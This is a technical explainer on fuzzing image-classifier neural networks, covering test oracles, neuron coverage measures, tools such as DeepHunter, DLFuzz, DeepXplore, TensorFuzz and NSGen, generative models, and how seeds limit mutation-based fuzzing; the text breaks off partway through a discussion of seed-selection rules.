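# Mutation-based and generation-based fuzzing of neural networks: diversity, seed dependence and distribution shift in test inputs

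## What are mutation-based and generation-based fuzzing of a neural network?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer produces many inputs, runs the software on each one and records the failures. Programmers have used it since the early 1990s, mostly to find crashes and security holes. Since 2017 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, mainly image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "7" or "cheetah". The failures of interest in these networks are wrong answers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gave an early example from a self-driving network of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. The network correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

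A mutation-based fuzzer makes new pictures by altering an existing one, called the seed. A generation-based fuzzer uses no seed and instead samples new pictures from a model that has learned from many pictures what the network's inputs look like. Both ideas come from ordinary software testing, where the difference between them is easier to see.

### Fuzzing ordinary software

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that feeds a stream of random characters to another program. Purely random input rarely reaches code that runs only on specific inputs. If that code requires a 32-bit input to equal 42, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/2³². An MP3 player is even harder to test this way because its parser rejects nearly every random string of bytes, so the code after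 the parser rarely runs.

A mutation-based fuzzer can get past an MP3 player's parser by flipping a few bits of a real MP3 file. Most of the file stays well formed, so the few abnormal values reach code beyond the parser. If the fuzzer flips K bits of an N-bit file, the mutation ratio is K/N, and Manès and colleagues report that no single ratio works well for every program. In a small example from The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing with Grammars*, one mutation turns "Hello World" into "Lello World".

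A generation-based fuzzer needs a description of the format instead of a sample file. For example, jsfunfuzz contains a grammar of JavaScript and writes random programs that are always syntactically correct. People usually write such a grammar by hand, but a fuzzer can also infer its model from examples. Learn&Fuzz trains a neural network on a collection of files and then samples new files from it. Only an inferred model works for images, because nobody can write a grammar for photographs of cheetahs. This kind of fuzzer still uses example files, but to train the model rather than as starting points for new inputs.

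Both kinds of fuzzer also need a bug oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. Early fuzzers counted a run as a failure only if the program crashed.

### What changes when the program is a classifier

A classifier receives a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels as an array of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The array passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function, often the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights come from training on labelled pictures. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the label is the class whose neuron has the largest value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines this formally.

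This computation can almost never crash, since any array of the right shape produces a label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast a square-root function, which should raise an error on a negative number, with a classifier of animal pictures, which returns the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. There is also no specification to check the label against. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, point out that a set of examples takes the place of a specification, and that a network usually has no separate code for rejecting bad input and no output that means "error". The usual measure of thorough testing, the share of program code that the tests execute, doesn't help either. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tried, a single random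 input executed all of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

A fuzzer for classifiers therefore needs its own oracle, most commonly the label of the seed. The fuzzer slightly alters a picture whose class is known and records a failure if the classifier's output differs from that class. This method needs no extra labelling, but it assumes label preservation, meaning that the altered picture still belongs to the seed's class. If the alteration changes the class and the network correctly outputs the new one, the oracle wrongly reports an error.

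Comparing the outputs of several models removes the need for a known label. DeepXplore runs several networks that perform the same task, starts from a seed on which they all agree, and changes it until one network's output differs from the others. This requires several trained networks (Pei and colleagues used three per dataset) and misses any mistake that all of them share. A disagreement also doesn't establish which network is wrong, and the majority answer is only a reasonable guess.

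People can settle such cases by looking at the picture, and Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors to do so. Human judgement is the closest thing to a ground truth for images, but it is far too slow to use inside the fuzzing loop, since DeepXplore produced on average one failure-inducing input per second on a laptop. In practice, people check a sample of the output afterwards. Even experts struggle to judge some kinds of input. A security professional, for example, cannot easily tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

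A generation-based fuzzer has no seed whose label it can copy. It can instead use disagreement between models, or it can have its generative model produce a picture of a particular class and treat that class as the right answer. The second option assumes that the generative model produces the requested class, just as mutation-based fuzzing assumes that altering a seed preserves its label.

### Meaningful pictures and the training distribution

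There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey per pixel. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which most of this research began, holds 70,000 of them. Digits that nobody has yet written would add many more, but still a tiny share of the total, since most random arrays of this size look like static, as *SINVAD* (2020) notes. Riccio and Tonella describe the meaningful images as a thin "semantic manifold" within the space of all pixel combinations. A fuzzer that changes pixels without regard to this manifold will eventually produce images outside it.

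The training distribution is the probability distribution of which the training pictures are a sample. It matters for testing because the accuracy expected of a classifier refers to it. In the notation of Dola and colleagues, with N for the network, S for the correct answer and V for the inputs that belong to the distribution, training aims at

Pr( N(x) = S(x) | x ∈ V ) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small tolerated error ε. Outside V the formula promises nothing. It is fairly easy to construct an image that resembles noise and that a network labels "cheetah" with high confidence, and such an image tells the developer little about how the network will do on cheetahs.

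Four properties of a test input are easy to confuse. A fuzzer might take a handwritten 3 from MNIST as its seed and lay a faint chequered pattern of grey squares over it.

- The result is *valid* in the sense of Riccio and Tonella, who ask whether a human can confidently give the input a label from the task's domain. Anyone can see a digit there.
- The alteration is *label-preserving*, because the digit is still a 3.
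- The picture is not *realistic*. No pen or scanner leaves such a pattern.
- It is probably not *in-distribution* either. A statistical model of MNIST, having met only clean backgrounds, would be likely to give it a low score.

Suppose the fuzzer instead closes the two gaps on the left of the same 3 with smooth strokes. The picture is valid, realistic and very likely in-distribution, but it shows an 8. A classifier that outputs "8" is right, but an oracle based on the seed's label records a failure.

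Only the in-distribution property can be computed without human judgement, and the result depends on the statistical model and the chosen cut-off. The word "valid" also has two meanings in the literature. Dola and colleagues use it for inputs that a generative model scores as likely, that is, in-distribution inputs, whereas Riccio and Tonella reserve it for inputs that people recognise. People recognise the grey-squared 3, but it would probably fail the statistical test.

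### Neuron coverage

Because code coverage is useless for networks, researchers have looked for a substitute inside the network. They hope that a test set which exercises more of the network's internal behaviour is more likely to expose errors. Many mutation-based fuzzers use a coverage measure of this kind to decide which altered inputs to keep. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on this approach, the earliest from 2017, in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*.

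Pei and colleagues proposed the first measure. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T. Neuron coverage is the share of covered neurons among all neurons N:

NC(T) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all", which must be a mistake for "for at least one", the reading used in later papers such as *RobOT* (2021). In Pei and colleagues' worked example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 0.625.

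A single threshold is a crude instrument, and Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced it with ranges. They first run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest output of every neuron, low(n) and high(n). For k-multisection coverage they cut the interval between the two into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

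Boundary coverage concerns the regions outside the interval. Each neuron has two of these, one above high(n) and one below low(n):

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above high(n) + neurons pushed below low(n)) / (2 × |N|)

A toy network of four neurons shows how the three behave. Each neuron's training outputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, the threshold t is 0.5, and k is 4, so the sections are 0.1–0.3, 0.3–0.5, 0.5–0.7 and 0.7–0.9. The test set has two pictures, x₁ and x₂.

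| Neuron | Output for x₁ | Output for x₂ | Above 0.5 at least once | Sections reached | Outside training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 0.20 | 0.60 | yes | 2 | no |
| n₂ | 0.40 | 0.35 | no | 1 | no |
| n₃ | 0.80 | 1.20 | yes | 1 | above |
| n₄ | 0.00 | 0.25 | no | 1 | below |

Neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The pictures reach five of the sixteen sections, so k-multisection coverage is about 31%. They also reach two of the eight outer regions, so boundary coverage is 25%.

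Suppose we add a third picture, consisting of static, for which the four outputs are 1.10, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.05. Neuron coverage rises to 75% and boundary coverage doubles to 50%, although the new picture contains no digit. K-multisection coverage does not change. By definition, boundary coverage can rise only when a test drives some neuron's output outside the range seen in training, and Ma and colleagues observe that inputs distributed like the training data will rarely do so. In their measurements on LeNet-4, a classifier of 148 neurons, the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 70.4% k-multisection coverage (with k = 1,000) but only 9.1% boundary coverage. They plausibly regarded the regions outside the training range as places where defects may hide. But a fuzzer guided by boundary coverage also moves its inputs away from the training data, which is one of several reasons why later authors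 came to doubt such measures.

### How a generative model produces a picture

A generation-based fuzzer for images uses a generative model instead of a grammar. This model is a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures resembling its training data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) compares the three architectures relevant here on five classification tasks.

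A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a mean and a variance for each dimension of a latent space, which has far fewer dimensions than the picture has pixels. The decoder rebuilds the picture from a vector sampled from the resulting normal distribution. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal one. Reducing the divergence keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so a fuzzer can generate a new picture without the encoder by drawing a vector from that distribution and decoding it. A trained VAE also reconstructs unfamiliar pictures less precisely than familiar ones, so researchers also use VAEs to judge whether a test input is in-distribution.

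A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts, but they are trained with opposing objectives. The generator G turns a random latent vector z into a picture. The discriminator D receives both real pictures x and generated ones, and returns the probability that a picture is real. In the original formulation, G is trained to minimise E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] and D to maximise it. In practice, training alternates between updating D to better separate real pictures from generated ones and updating G so that its pictures score higher. After training, only the generator is needed. A plain GAN has no encoder, so there is no direct way to look up the latent vector of a given seed. It can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of picture that score well and underrepresents the rest of the training data, making the tests less diverse.

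A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer mixes random noise into a real picture x₀ in varying amounts, according to x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where ε is the noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t grows. The network learns to estimate ε from the noisy picture. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it estimates, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps until a clean picture remains. A class label or written description, supplied at each step, can guide the result towards a particular subject. Each step requires another pass through the network, so a diffusion model is normally slower than a VAE or a GAN, which need only one.

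Some tools combine the two approaches. In latent-space mutation, a tool alters a point in a generative model's latent space and decodes the result, so it changes one plausible image into another instead of editing raw pixels.

### The claim for generation

*FuzzGAN* (2022), which presents a fuzzer built on a GAN, makes the plainest case for abandoning seeds. According to its abstract, mutated test cases "usually lack diversity and have distribution deflection from the original DNN input space", meaning that they are too similar to one another and drift away from the kind of images the network was made for. The abstract describes the generated tests as "realistic, diverse and valid" and reports high neuron coverage. The experiments covered two networks of classical structure.

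This is several claims, and each could be true without the others. The 3 under its grey squares is outside the training distribution but is still a fair test of a classifier. A generated digit may be in-distribution and have the wrong expected label. Diversity is also ambiguous, because test inputs can differ in how they look or in the failures they cause, and a thousand different-looking pictures may all expose the same weakness.

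## How does a mutation-based fuzzer turn one seed into many test inputs?

A mutation-based fuzzer gets many test inputs from one seed by using some of the mutants as new seeds. It alters a seed image, runs the network on the result, and keeps the altered image as a new seed if the network's neurons respond to it in a new way. One handwritten digit can therefore yield hundreds of test images, some of them altered several times. The scheme comes from conventional software fuzzers such as AFL, which keeps a mutated file if it makes the program execute new code.

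### The fuzzing loop

DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image classifiers that first appeared in 2018, follows this scheme closely. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe its parts. Before the loop starts, DeepHunter records each neuron's training range for k-multisection and boundary coverage. It then works as follows:

1. Fill a queue with seeds, which are test pictures that the network already classifies correctly.
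2. Select one seed from the queue.
3. Mutate it to produce one or more new pictures.
4. Discard any mutant that differs too much from the original, because the original's label may no longer fit it.
5. Run the network on each remaining mutant and record the neurons' outputs.
6. If the network gives the mutant a different label from the seed, save the mutant as a failure.
7. If the label is the same, check whether the mutant raises coverage. Add it to the queue if it does and discard it if it doesn't.
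8. Go back to step 2, until the time or the number of iterations runs out.

For step 7, DeepHunter keeps an array of zeros and ones. Neuron coverage needs one entry per neuron, and k-multisection coverage needs k entries per neuron, so a network of 148 neurons with k = 1,000 needs 148,000 entries. A mutant raises coverage if it turns at least one zero into a one. The assumption behind this step is that mutants of a picture that puts the network into an unfamiliar state are more likely to cause an error, even if the picture itself does not.

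The loop gives the developer two sets of pictures, the failures and the final queue. The queue holds pictures that the network classified correctly and that together reach high coverage. Xie and colleagues suggest rerunning the queue after each update to the network to check whether the update broke anything.

The choice of seed in step 2 matters, and fuzzers make it in different ways. Fuzzers for ordinary software often pick the newest entry in the queue, because mutants of a file that has just reached a new branch of the code will probably reach neighbouring branches. TensorFuzz and the driving-system fuzzer DeepTest also favour the newest entries. DeepHunter can instead pick seeds uniformly at random, or make a seed less likely to be picked the more often it has been used. The second rule stops the descendants of a few seeds from taking up most of the run.

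### Changing pixels along the gradient

One way to carry out step 3 is to calculate which pixel changes would bring the network closer to a mistake. A training algorithm calculates how the error changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A gradient-guided fuzzer keeps the weights fixed and calculates how some objective changes with each pixel. If the derivative for a pixel is positive, making that pixel slightly brighter raises the objective. The fuzzer changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the objective, then repeats the calculation on the new picture. This procedure, called gradient ascent, requires full access to the network's internals.

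DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies gradient ascent to several networks at once. As Dola and colleagues describe it, DeepXplore jointly maximises neuron coverage and the differences between the networks' predictions. For a seed that every network assigns to class c, the objective is

obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and j is the network that DeepXplore tries to make disagree with the others. The sum is large when the other networks assign c a high probability. The second term, weighted by λ₁, increases as network j's confidence in c falls. The last term, weighted by λ₂, is the output of a neuron n that no input has yet activated, so raising it enough to activate n adds to coverage.

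Suppose three networks each assign a probability of 0.9 to the label "7" for a picture of a 7, neuron n has an output of 0.1, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5. The objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. After some steps, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.80 for two of the networks and 0.30 for network j, and the neuron's output is 0.4. The objective is now 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.55. If network j now assigns a higher probability to another digit than to "7", the networks disagree and DeepXplore saves the picture.

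Following the gradient freely would scatter small changes over the whole picture in a pattern that no camera produces. DeepXplore therefore applies one of three constraints to the gradient before using it. The light constraint makes all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount. The occlusion constraint confines the change to one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. The blackout constraint darkens several tiny patches to imitate dirt. These constraints restrict the kind of change DeepXplore makes, but the change can still be quite large.

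Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks. DLFuzz compares one network's answer on the mutant with the same network's answer on the original. If the two pictures show the same thing and the labels differ, at least one label must be wrong, so DLFuzz doesn't need to know the true class. Its objective is

obj(x) = Σ_{i=1..k} c_i − c + λ · Σ_{j=1..m} n_j

where c is the network's confidence in its original label, and the c_i are its confidences in the k next most likely labels. Raising this first part pushes the picture across the boundary between the original class and its closest rivals. The n_j are the outputs of m neurons that DLFuzz wants to activate, and λ balances the two aims. The default values are k = 4 and m = 10.

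DLFuzz has four strategies for choosing those neurons. It can pick the neurons that past inputs activated most often, those activated least often, those with the largest weights, or those with output close to the activation threshold. The arguments for these strategies are loose. Guo and colleagues justify choosing the most or least activated neurons by analogy with ordinary programs, where code that runs very often or very rarely is more likely to contain defects. The four strategies performed about equally well in their tests.

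Unlike DeepHunter, DLFuzz keeps a separate queue for each original picture and continues until that queue is empty. A mutant joins the queue if it raises neuron coverage by enough and its L2 distance from the original picture (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is below 0.02. Because DLFuzz measures this distance from the original rather than from the mutant's immediate parent, small changes cannot add up unnoticed over several rounds. The required gain in coverage shrinks during the run because new coverage becomes harder to find.

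DLFuzz uses the 0.02 distance limit only to choose which mutants to mutate again. It counts any mutant whose label changes as a failure, so failures can exceed the limit. On two of the MNIST networks, the failures had average distances of 0.27 and 0.28. On the three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the averages were between 0.010 and 0.017.

### Transforming the whole picture

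DeepHunter carries out step 3 without gradients, by picking from eight image transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise). The other four (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation) are affine, meaning they move the picture's contents while keeping straight lines straight. Xie and colleagues rejected the bit flips and block replacements of traditional fuzzers because people often cannot recognise the resulting images.

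DeepHunter's oracle relies on label preservation. If O(x) is the correct answer for a picture x, then a mutant x′ should satisfy O(x′) = O(x). Software testers call this kind of rule, which links the correct answers for two inputs, a metamorphic relation.

Repeated transformations can break the relation. A 6 that a fuzzer rotates by 30 degrees is still a 6, but after six such rotations it is a 9. DeepHunter therefore applies an affine transformation at most once between a seed and any of its descendants. Pixel-value transformations may occur many times, so they need a limit on their combined effect. DeepHunter uses two parameters, α and β, both between 0 and 1:

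- If fewer than α × (number of pixels) have changed, they may have changed by any amount.
- If more have changed, no pixel may have changed by more than β × 255, where 255 is the difference between black and white.

A few specks of white noise satisfy the first condition, and a slight brightening of the whole image satisfies the second. An image with many large changes satisfies neither. When a line of mutants includes an affine transformation, DeepHunter compares later mutants with the transformed seed. Otherwise even a small rotation would fail both conditions, because it turns many pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white without changing the digit.

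In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024), Huang, Sun and colleagues used the same kind of limits, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 taken from earlier work. They say that every mutant must meet both limits. Taken literally, this would forbid changing the brightness of a whole photograph, which is one of their own transformations. DeepHunter's version makes more sense because a mutant has to meet only one of them.

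### One digit in the loop

For example, the seed might be a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7, with a white stroke (255) on a black background (0), which the network classifies correctly. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, up to 156 of a mutant's 784 pixels may differ from the seed by any amount. If more than 156 pixels differ, none may differ by more than 102.

DeepHunter first rotates the digit by 10 degrees. It doesn't apply the pixel limits to this rotation because this is the one affine change it permits in this line of descent. Suppose the network still classifies the picture as a 7, and three neurons reach parts of their range that no earlier picture reached. DeepHunter then adds the rotated 7 to the queue. It will compare all its descendants with the rotated version and will not rotate, shift, scale or shear them.

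Some iterations later, DeepHunter selects the rotated 7 and adds 40 to every pixel. The white pixels stay at the maximum of 255, but the whole background changes. That is far more than 156 pixels, so the limit of 102 on the change to each pixel applies. The largest change is 40, so the brightened picture passes. If the network again outputs "7" and coverage rises again, this mutant also joins the queue.

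DeepHunter now blurs the brightened 7, replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it. One pixel just beside the stroke was black in the rotated picture, with three white neighbours and five black ones. Brightening raised the six black pixels in its block to 40, so the blur gives it the value (3 × 255 + 6 × 40) / 9 ≈ 112. This is 112 more than in the rotated picture, which exceeds the limit, so DeepHunter discards the blurred mutant without running the network on it.

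So the queue gains the rotated 7 and the brightened 7. The blurred mutant failed because the limit applies to the total change since the rotation, not because the blur was especially strong. If DeepHunter had blurred the rotated 7 directly, the same pixel would have risen only to 85.

If the network had classified the brightened 7 as a "1", DeepHunter would have saved that picture as a failure and stopped mutating it.

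### TensorFuzz's measure of novelty

TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow presented in 2019, runs a similar loop but defines coverage without counting neurons or sections. For each picture it records an activation vector, the list of outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer. A picture is new if its vector is far from every vector that TensorFuzz has already stored:

min over stored vectors a′ of ‖a(x) − a′‖ > L

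The user sets the distance threshold L. In the four-neuron example from the previous section, picture x₁ has the activation vector (0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.00) and x₂ has (0.60, 0.35, 1.20, 0.25). The distance between them is √(0.16 + 0.0025 + 0.16 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.62. If TensorFuzz has stored x₁ and L is 0.5, it also stores x₂. If L is 1, it rejects x₂ as too similar. The picture of static, with the vector (1.10, 0.95, 0.85, 0.05), is 1.06 away from x₁ and 0.88 away from x₂, so TensorFuzz stores it under either setting. Like boundary coverage, a distance measure can reward a picture that contains no digit.

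Comparing each new vector with every stored one becomes slow as the collection grows, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate search for the nearest neighbour. The distance L is harder to choose. When Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to the ResNet50 network, they set L to 10 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and to 100 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The fuzzer kept 84 mutants in the CIFAR-10 runs and 9,999 in the CIFAR-100 runs. This gap is so large that the number of "new" pictures probably depends as much on L as on the network.

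TensorFuzz also targeted different faults. According to Dola and colleagues, it looked for numerical problems in trained networks and disagreements between a network and its quantised version, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. A numerical problem, such as an output that isn't a number, is one of the few network failures that are as visible as a program crash, and detecting it requires no label or human judgement.

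### What the first experiments found

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six networks, three for MNIST and three for ImageNet, using 20 random seeds for each. DLFuzz found 135% to 585% more failures, and its changes to the images were about 90% smaller on average. Its neuron coverage was only 1.1% to 5.6% higher. DLFuzz usually needed less time per failure, but on ResNet50, which has 94,056 neurons, it needed 59% more because selecting neurons took a long time.

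On LeNet-1, a small MNIST network, DeepXplore found 20 failures from 20 seeds and DLFuzz found 47. DeepXplore appears to have stopped after one failure per seed, whereas DLFuzz keeps mutating and can return several variants of the same picture. Some of the additional failures may therefore be near-duplicates, which a count of failures does not distinguish from failures with different causes.

Guo and colleagues also checked all 366 of DLFuzz's failures and found none in which the subject of the picture had changed. This supports the oracle, at least for changes this small, although they were checking a tool they had built. The check doesn't show whether the pictures are in-distribution, and Dola and colleagues later judged many of them to be out-of-distribution. Retraining three MNIST networks with 114 of the failures added to the training data raised the networks' accuracy by up to 1.8%.

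Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4, another small MNIST network, starting from 500 seeds. They varied the coverage measure in one experiment and the seed selection method in the other.

| Coverage measure (frequency-aware seed selection) | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 2,032 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,858 |
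| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,743 |
| K-multisection coverage | 1,124 |
| No guidance | 390 |

Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image. Strong neuron activation coverage is boundary coverage limited to the regions above the training range. Fuzzing found far more errors with any of the five measures as guidance than with no guidance. It found the most with the crudest measure and the fewest with the finest, k-multisection coverage, so measuring the neurons more finely evidently did not help to find errors here.

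When neuron coverage guided the fuzzer, seed selection mattered even more than the choice of coverage measure. Frequency-aware selection found 2,096 errors and uniform random selection found 2,030, while the recency rules from TensorFuzz and DeepTest found 680 and 677. Since random selection did almost as well as frequency-aware selection, most of the benefit seems to come from not concentrating on the newest mutants. The comparison used only the selection rules from TensorFuzz and DeepTest, so it provides little evidence about the complete fuzzers, and all the counts come from one small network.

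*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested the fuzzer on a larger scale and similarly found that diversity mattered more than recency in seed selection, both for coverage and for finding defects. In the best reported result, 98% of the mutants kept the meaning of their seed, which suggests that the limits on affine and pixel changes largely work as intended. Measures that target regions outside the training range helped find defects introduced by quantisation.

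### New guidance, old operators

Later researchers have mostly worked on how to guide the fuzzer. The 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing by Guo and colleagues, a different group from DLFuzz's, still describes test generation as repeated mutation of seeds, with coverage as the feedback. Coverage can now influence both which seed the fuzzer selects and how it mutates that seed. Some recent fuzzers also use coverage to reduce a large collection of unlabelled pictures to a smaller set, which becomes the seed pool.

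NSGen, a 2024 fuzzer by Huang and colleagues, is designed to compare what the active neurons represent instead of counting them. It is based on the premise that several neurons in a layer often respond to the same visible feature, such as a cockatoo's crest. A mutant that activates one more "crest" neuron raises neuron coverage, but it probably doesn't make the network do anything new.

NSGen first prepares a short description of every neuron. For each neuron, it collects the 15 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly and marks the regions responsible. A captioning model then proposes descriptions d of these regions X, and NSGen picks the one that maximises log p(d | X) − log p(d). Subtracting log p(d) penalises descriptions that would suit almost any neuron.

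During fuzzing, NSGen finds the neuron in each of several layers that contributed most to the network's answer, for both the seed and the mutant. It then writes a sentence for each picture in the form "a photo of [predicted class labels] with [descriptions of the chosen neurons]". CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, converts both sentences into vectors. NSGen keeps the mutant if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below a threshold, which is 0.81 for CIFAR-10 and 0.72 for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues set the threshold by mutating a sample of training pictures and taking the lower quartile of the similarities, so about a quarter of those mutants would have passed.

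Huang and colleagues compared NSGen with 12 coverage criteria on three networks and four collections of photographs. To isolate the effect of the guidance, all 13 methods used the same mutation operators and started from 1,000 random test photographs, and each run ended after 10,000 iterations or six hours. NSGen found 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than NLC, a criterion that measures the joint activity of all neurons in a layer and that they regard as the state of the art.

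TensorFuzz's distance criterion sometimes found more faults than NLC. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-100, it found 9,320 and NLC found 7,505. NSGen found 9,653, less than 4% more than TensorFuzz's criterion. On CIFAR-10, however, TensorFuzz's criterion found only 55 faults, against 8,075 for NSGen, so NSGen's clearest advantage over it is more consistent performance across the two datasets.

The sentences probably also help NSGen's score because they include the network's predicted labels. A mutant that the network misclassifies gets a different sentence from its seed almost automatically, which makes NSGen more likely to keep it. Between 80% and 99% of the mutants that NSGen kept were faults, and some of this must come from selecting on the label instead of on the neurons' meaning. NSGen also returns every mutant it keeps to the pool, including those the network already gets wrong, so one misclassified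 picture can lead to many related faults. DeepHunter sets failures aside instead.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the faults were spread over many classes. On ImageNet, the faults found with NSGen covered 51 more classes on average than those found with NLC. On CIFAR-10, nearly every method found faults in all ten classes, but the faults found with NSGen were less evenly distributed than those found with most other criteria.

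Like DeepHunter, NSGen changes an image's brightness and contrast, blurs it, and applies the same four affine transformations. It adds only style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of another image, chosen from 5,935 styles. This makes the mutants look much more varied, but each one is still a version of one of the 1,000 starting pictures, and NSGen relies on that picture's label to decide whether the network is wrong.

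## How much do the seeds limit what a mutation-based fuzzer can find?

A mutation-based fuzzer can only find failures on images that its operators can make from its seeds. If no seed has a certain feature and no operator can add it, the fuzzer never tests the network on that feature. How much this matters depends on the operators and on how many of its seeds the fuzzer actually uses, which can be surprisingly few.

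### The region around each seed

For a seed s, let R(s) be the set of pictures that the permitted mutations can produce from s, singly or in sequence. Every picture that the fuzzer runs on the network then belongs to the union of these regions over the seed set S:

R(S) = ⋃ R(s), for all s in S

A longer run visits more of this union but doesn't enlarge it. Coverage feedback doesn't enlarge it either, and only steers the fuzzer towards some parts of it. So if a feature appears nowhere in R(S), the network could fail on every picture that has it and the fuzzer would report none of those failures.

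Many people write a 7 with a short bar through the stem. Suppose a developer picks 200 MNIST digits as seeds and none of the sevens has a bar. Rotating, blurring or brightening these seeds won't add one, so if the network misclassifies barred sevens as fours, the developer won't learn it from this run. Including a single barred seven would expose the error, but the developer would first have to notice that the seeds lacked one.

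Noise complicates the example, because a noise operator can in principle draw anything. With α = 0.2, DeepHunter's limits allow 156 pixels to change freely, and a bar needs only 20 white pixels, so the crossed seven is in R(s). But if the operator turns 20 randomly chosen pixels white, the chance that they form one particular bar is about 1 in 10³⁹. That chance stays negligible even if millions of different bars would do, so in practice the fuzzer won't produce a crossed seven this way. An operator that painted short bright rectangles at random places would sometimes cross a seven, so the operators limit what the fuzzer can find as much as the seeds do.

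Some fuzzers have very few operators. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) used only contrast, blur and brightness, although their fuzzer could apply these to separate areas of a picture. They left out rotation and the other affine transformations because these can make a picture unrecognisable, so their fuzzer can't tilt a digit such as a seven.

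DeepHunter and DLFuzz limit the accumulated change to a seed, not just the change at each step, so more rounds of mutation let the fuzzer explore R(s) more thoroughly without enlarging it. Without any limit, R(s) would be the whole space of pixel combinations, because each mutant that joins the queue becomes the starting point for further changes, and enough rounds of noise could turn any picture into any other.

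Even without such a limit, inputs in R(s) are useful only if the seed's label is still correct for them, because the oracle relies on that label. A crossed seven meets this condition because it is still a 7, and the fuzzer misses it only because no operator draws bars.

### Which seeds the fuzzer picks

A fuzzer can search all of R(S) only if it mutates every seed in S. Whether it does depends on its selection rule, and the early rules were not designed to ensure that it does.

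In each iteration, TensorFuzz by default picks at random from six pictures: the five newest entries in the queue and one drawn at random from the whole queue. Only one pick in six can therefore be an older seed, which is about 2,500 picks in a run of 15,000 iterations.

Under DeepHunter's frequency-aware rule, a queue entry s that the fuzzer has already mutated g(s) times has the selection probability

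P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ while g(s) < (1 − p_min) · γ, and p_min after that

With γ = 5 and p_min = 0.2, a new entry starts at 1, falls to 0.6 after two mutations and stays at 0.2 from the fourth onwards. This makes the fuzzer less likely to keep picking the same image, but it doesn't limit how often it picks images descended from the same seed, because every mutant that joins the queue also starts at 1. A seed and its thirty descendants in the queue are therefore still picked far more often, taken together, than a seed with no descendants.

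Li and colleagues combined the number of past selections with the coverage gained. Their frequency-based sampling uses two probabilities, where x is the number of times the fuzzer has selected a seed, c is the latest gain in coverage, and the fuzzer is in round t of T:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(ax + b)), with a > 0

P₂ = c^(1 / (1 + t⁴/T³))

The final probability is (1 − t/T) · P₁ + (t/T) · P₂. Early in the run, P₁ dominates and favours seeds the fuzzer has rarely selected. Later, P₂ dominates and gives high priority even to tiny gains, because new coverage has become hard to find. In a run of 20 rounds, a gain of 0.001 makes P₂ about 0.001 in round 2 but about 0.72 in round 20.

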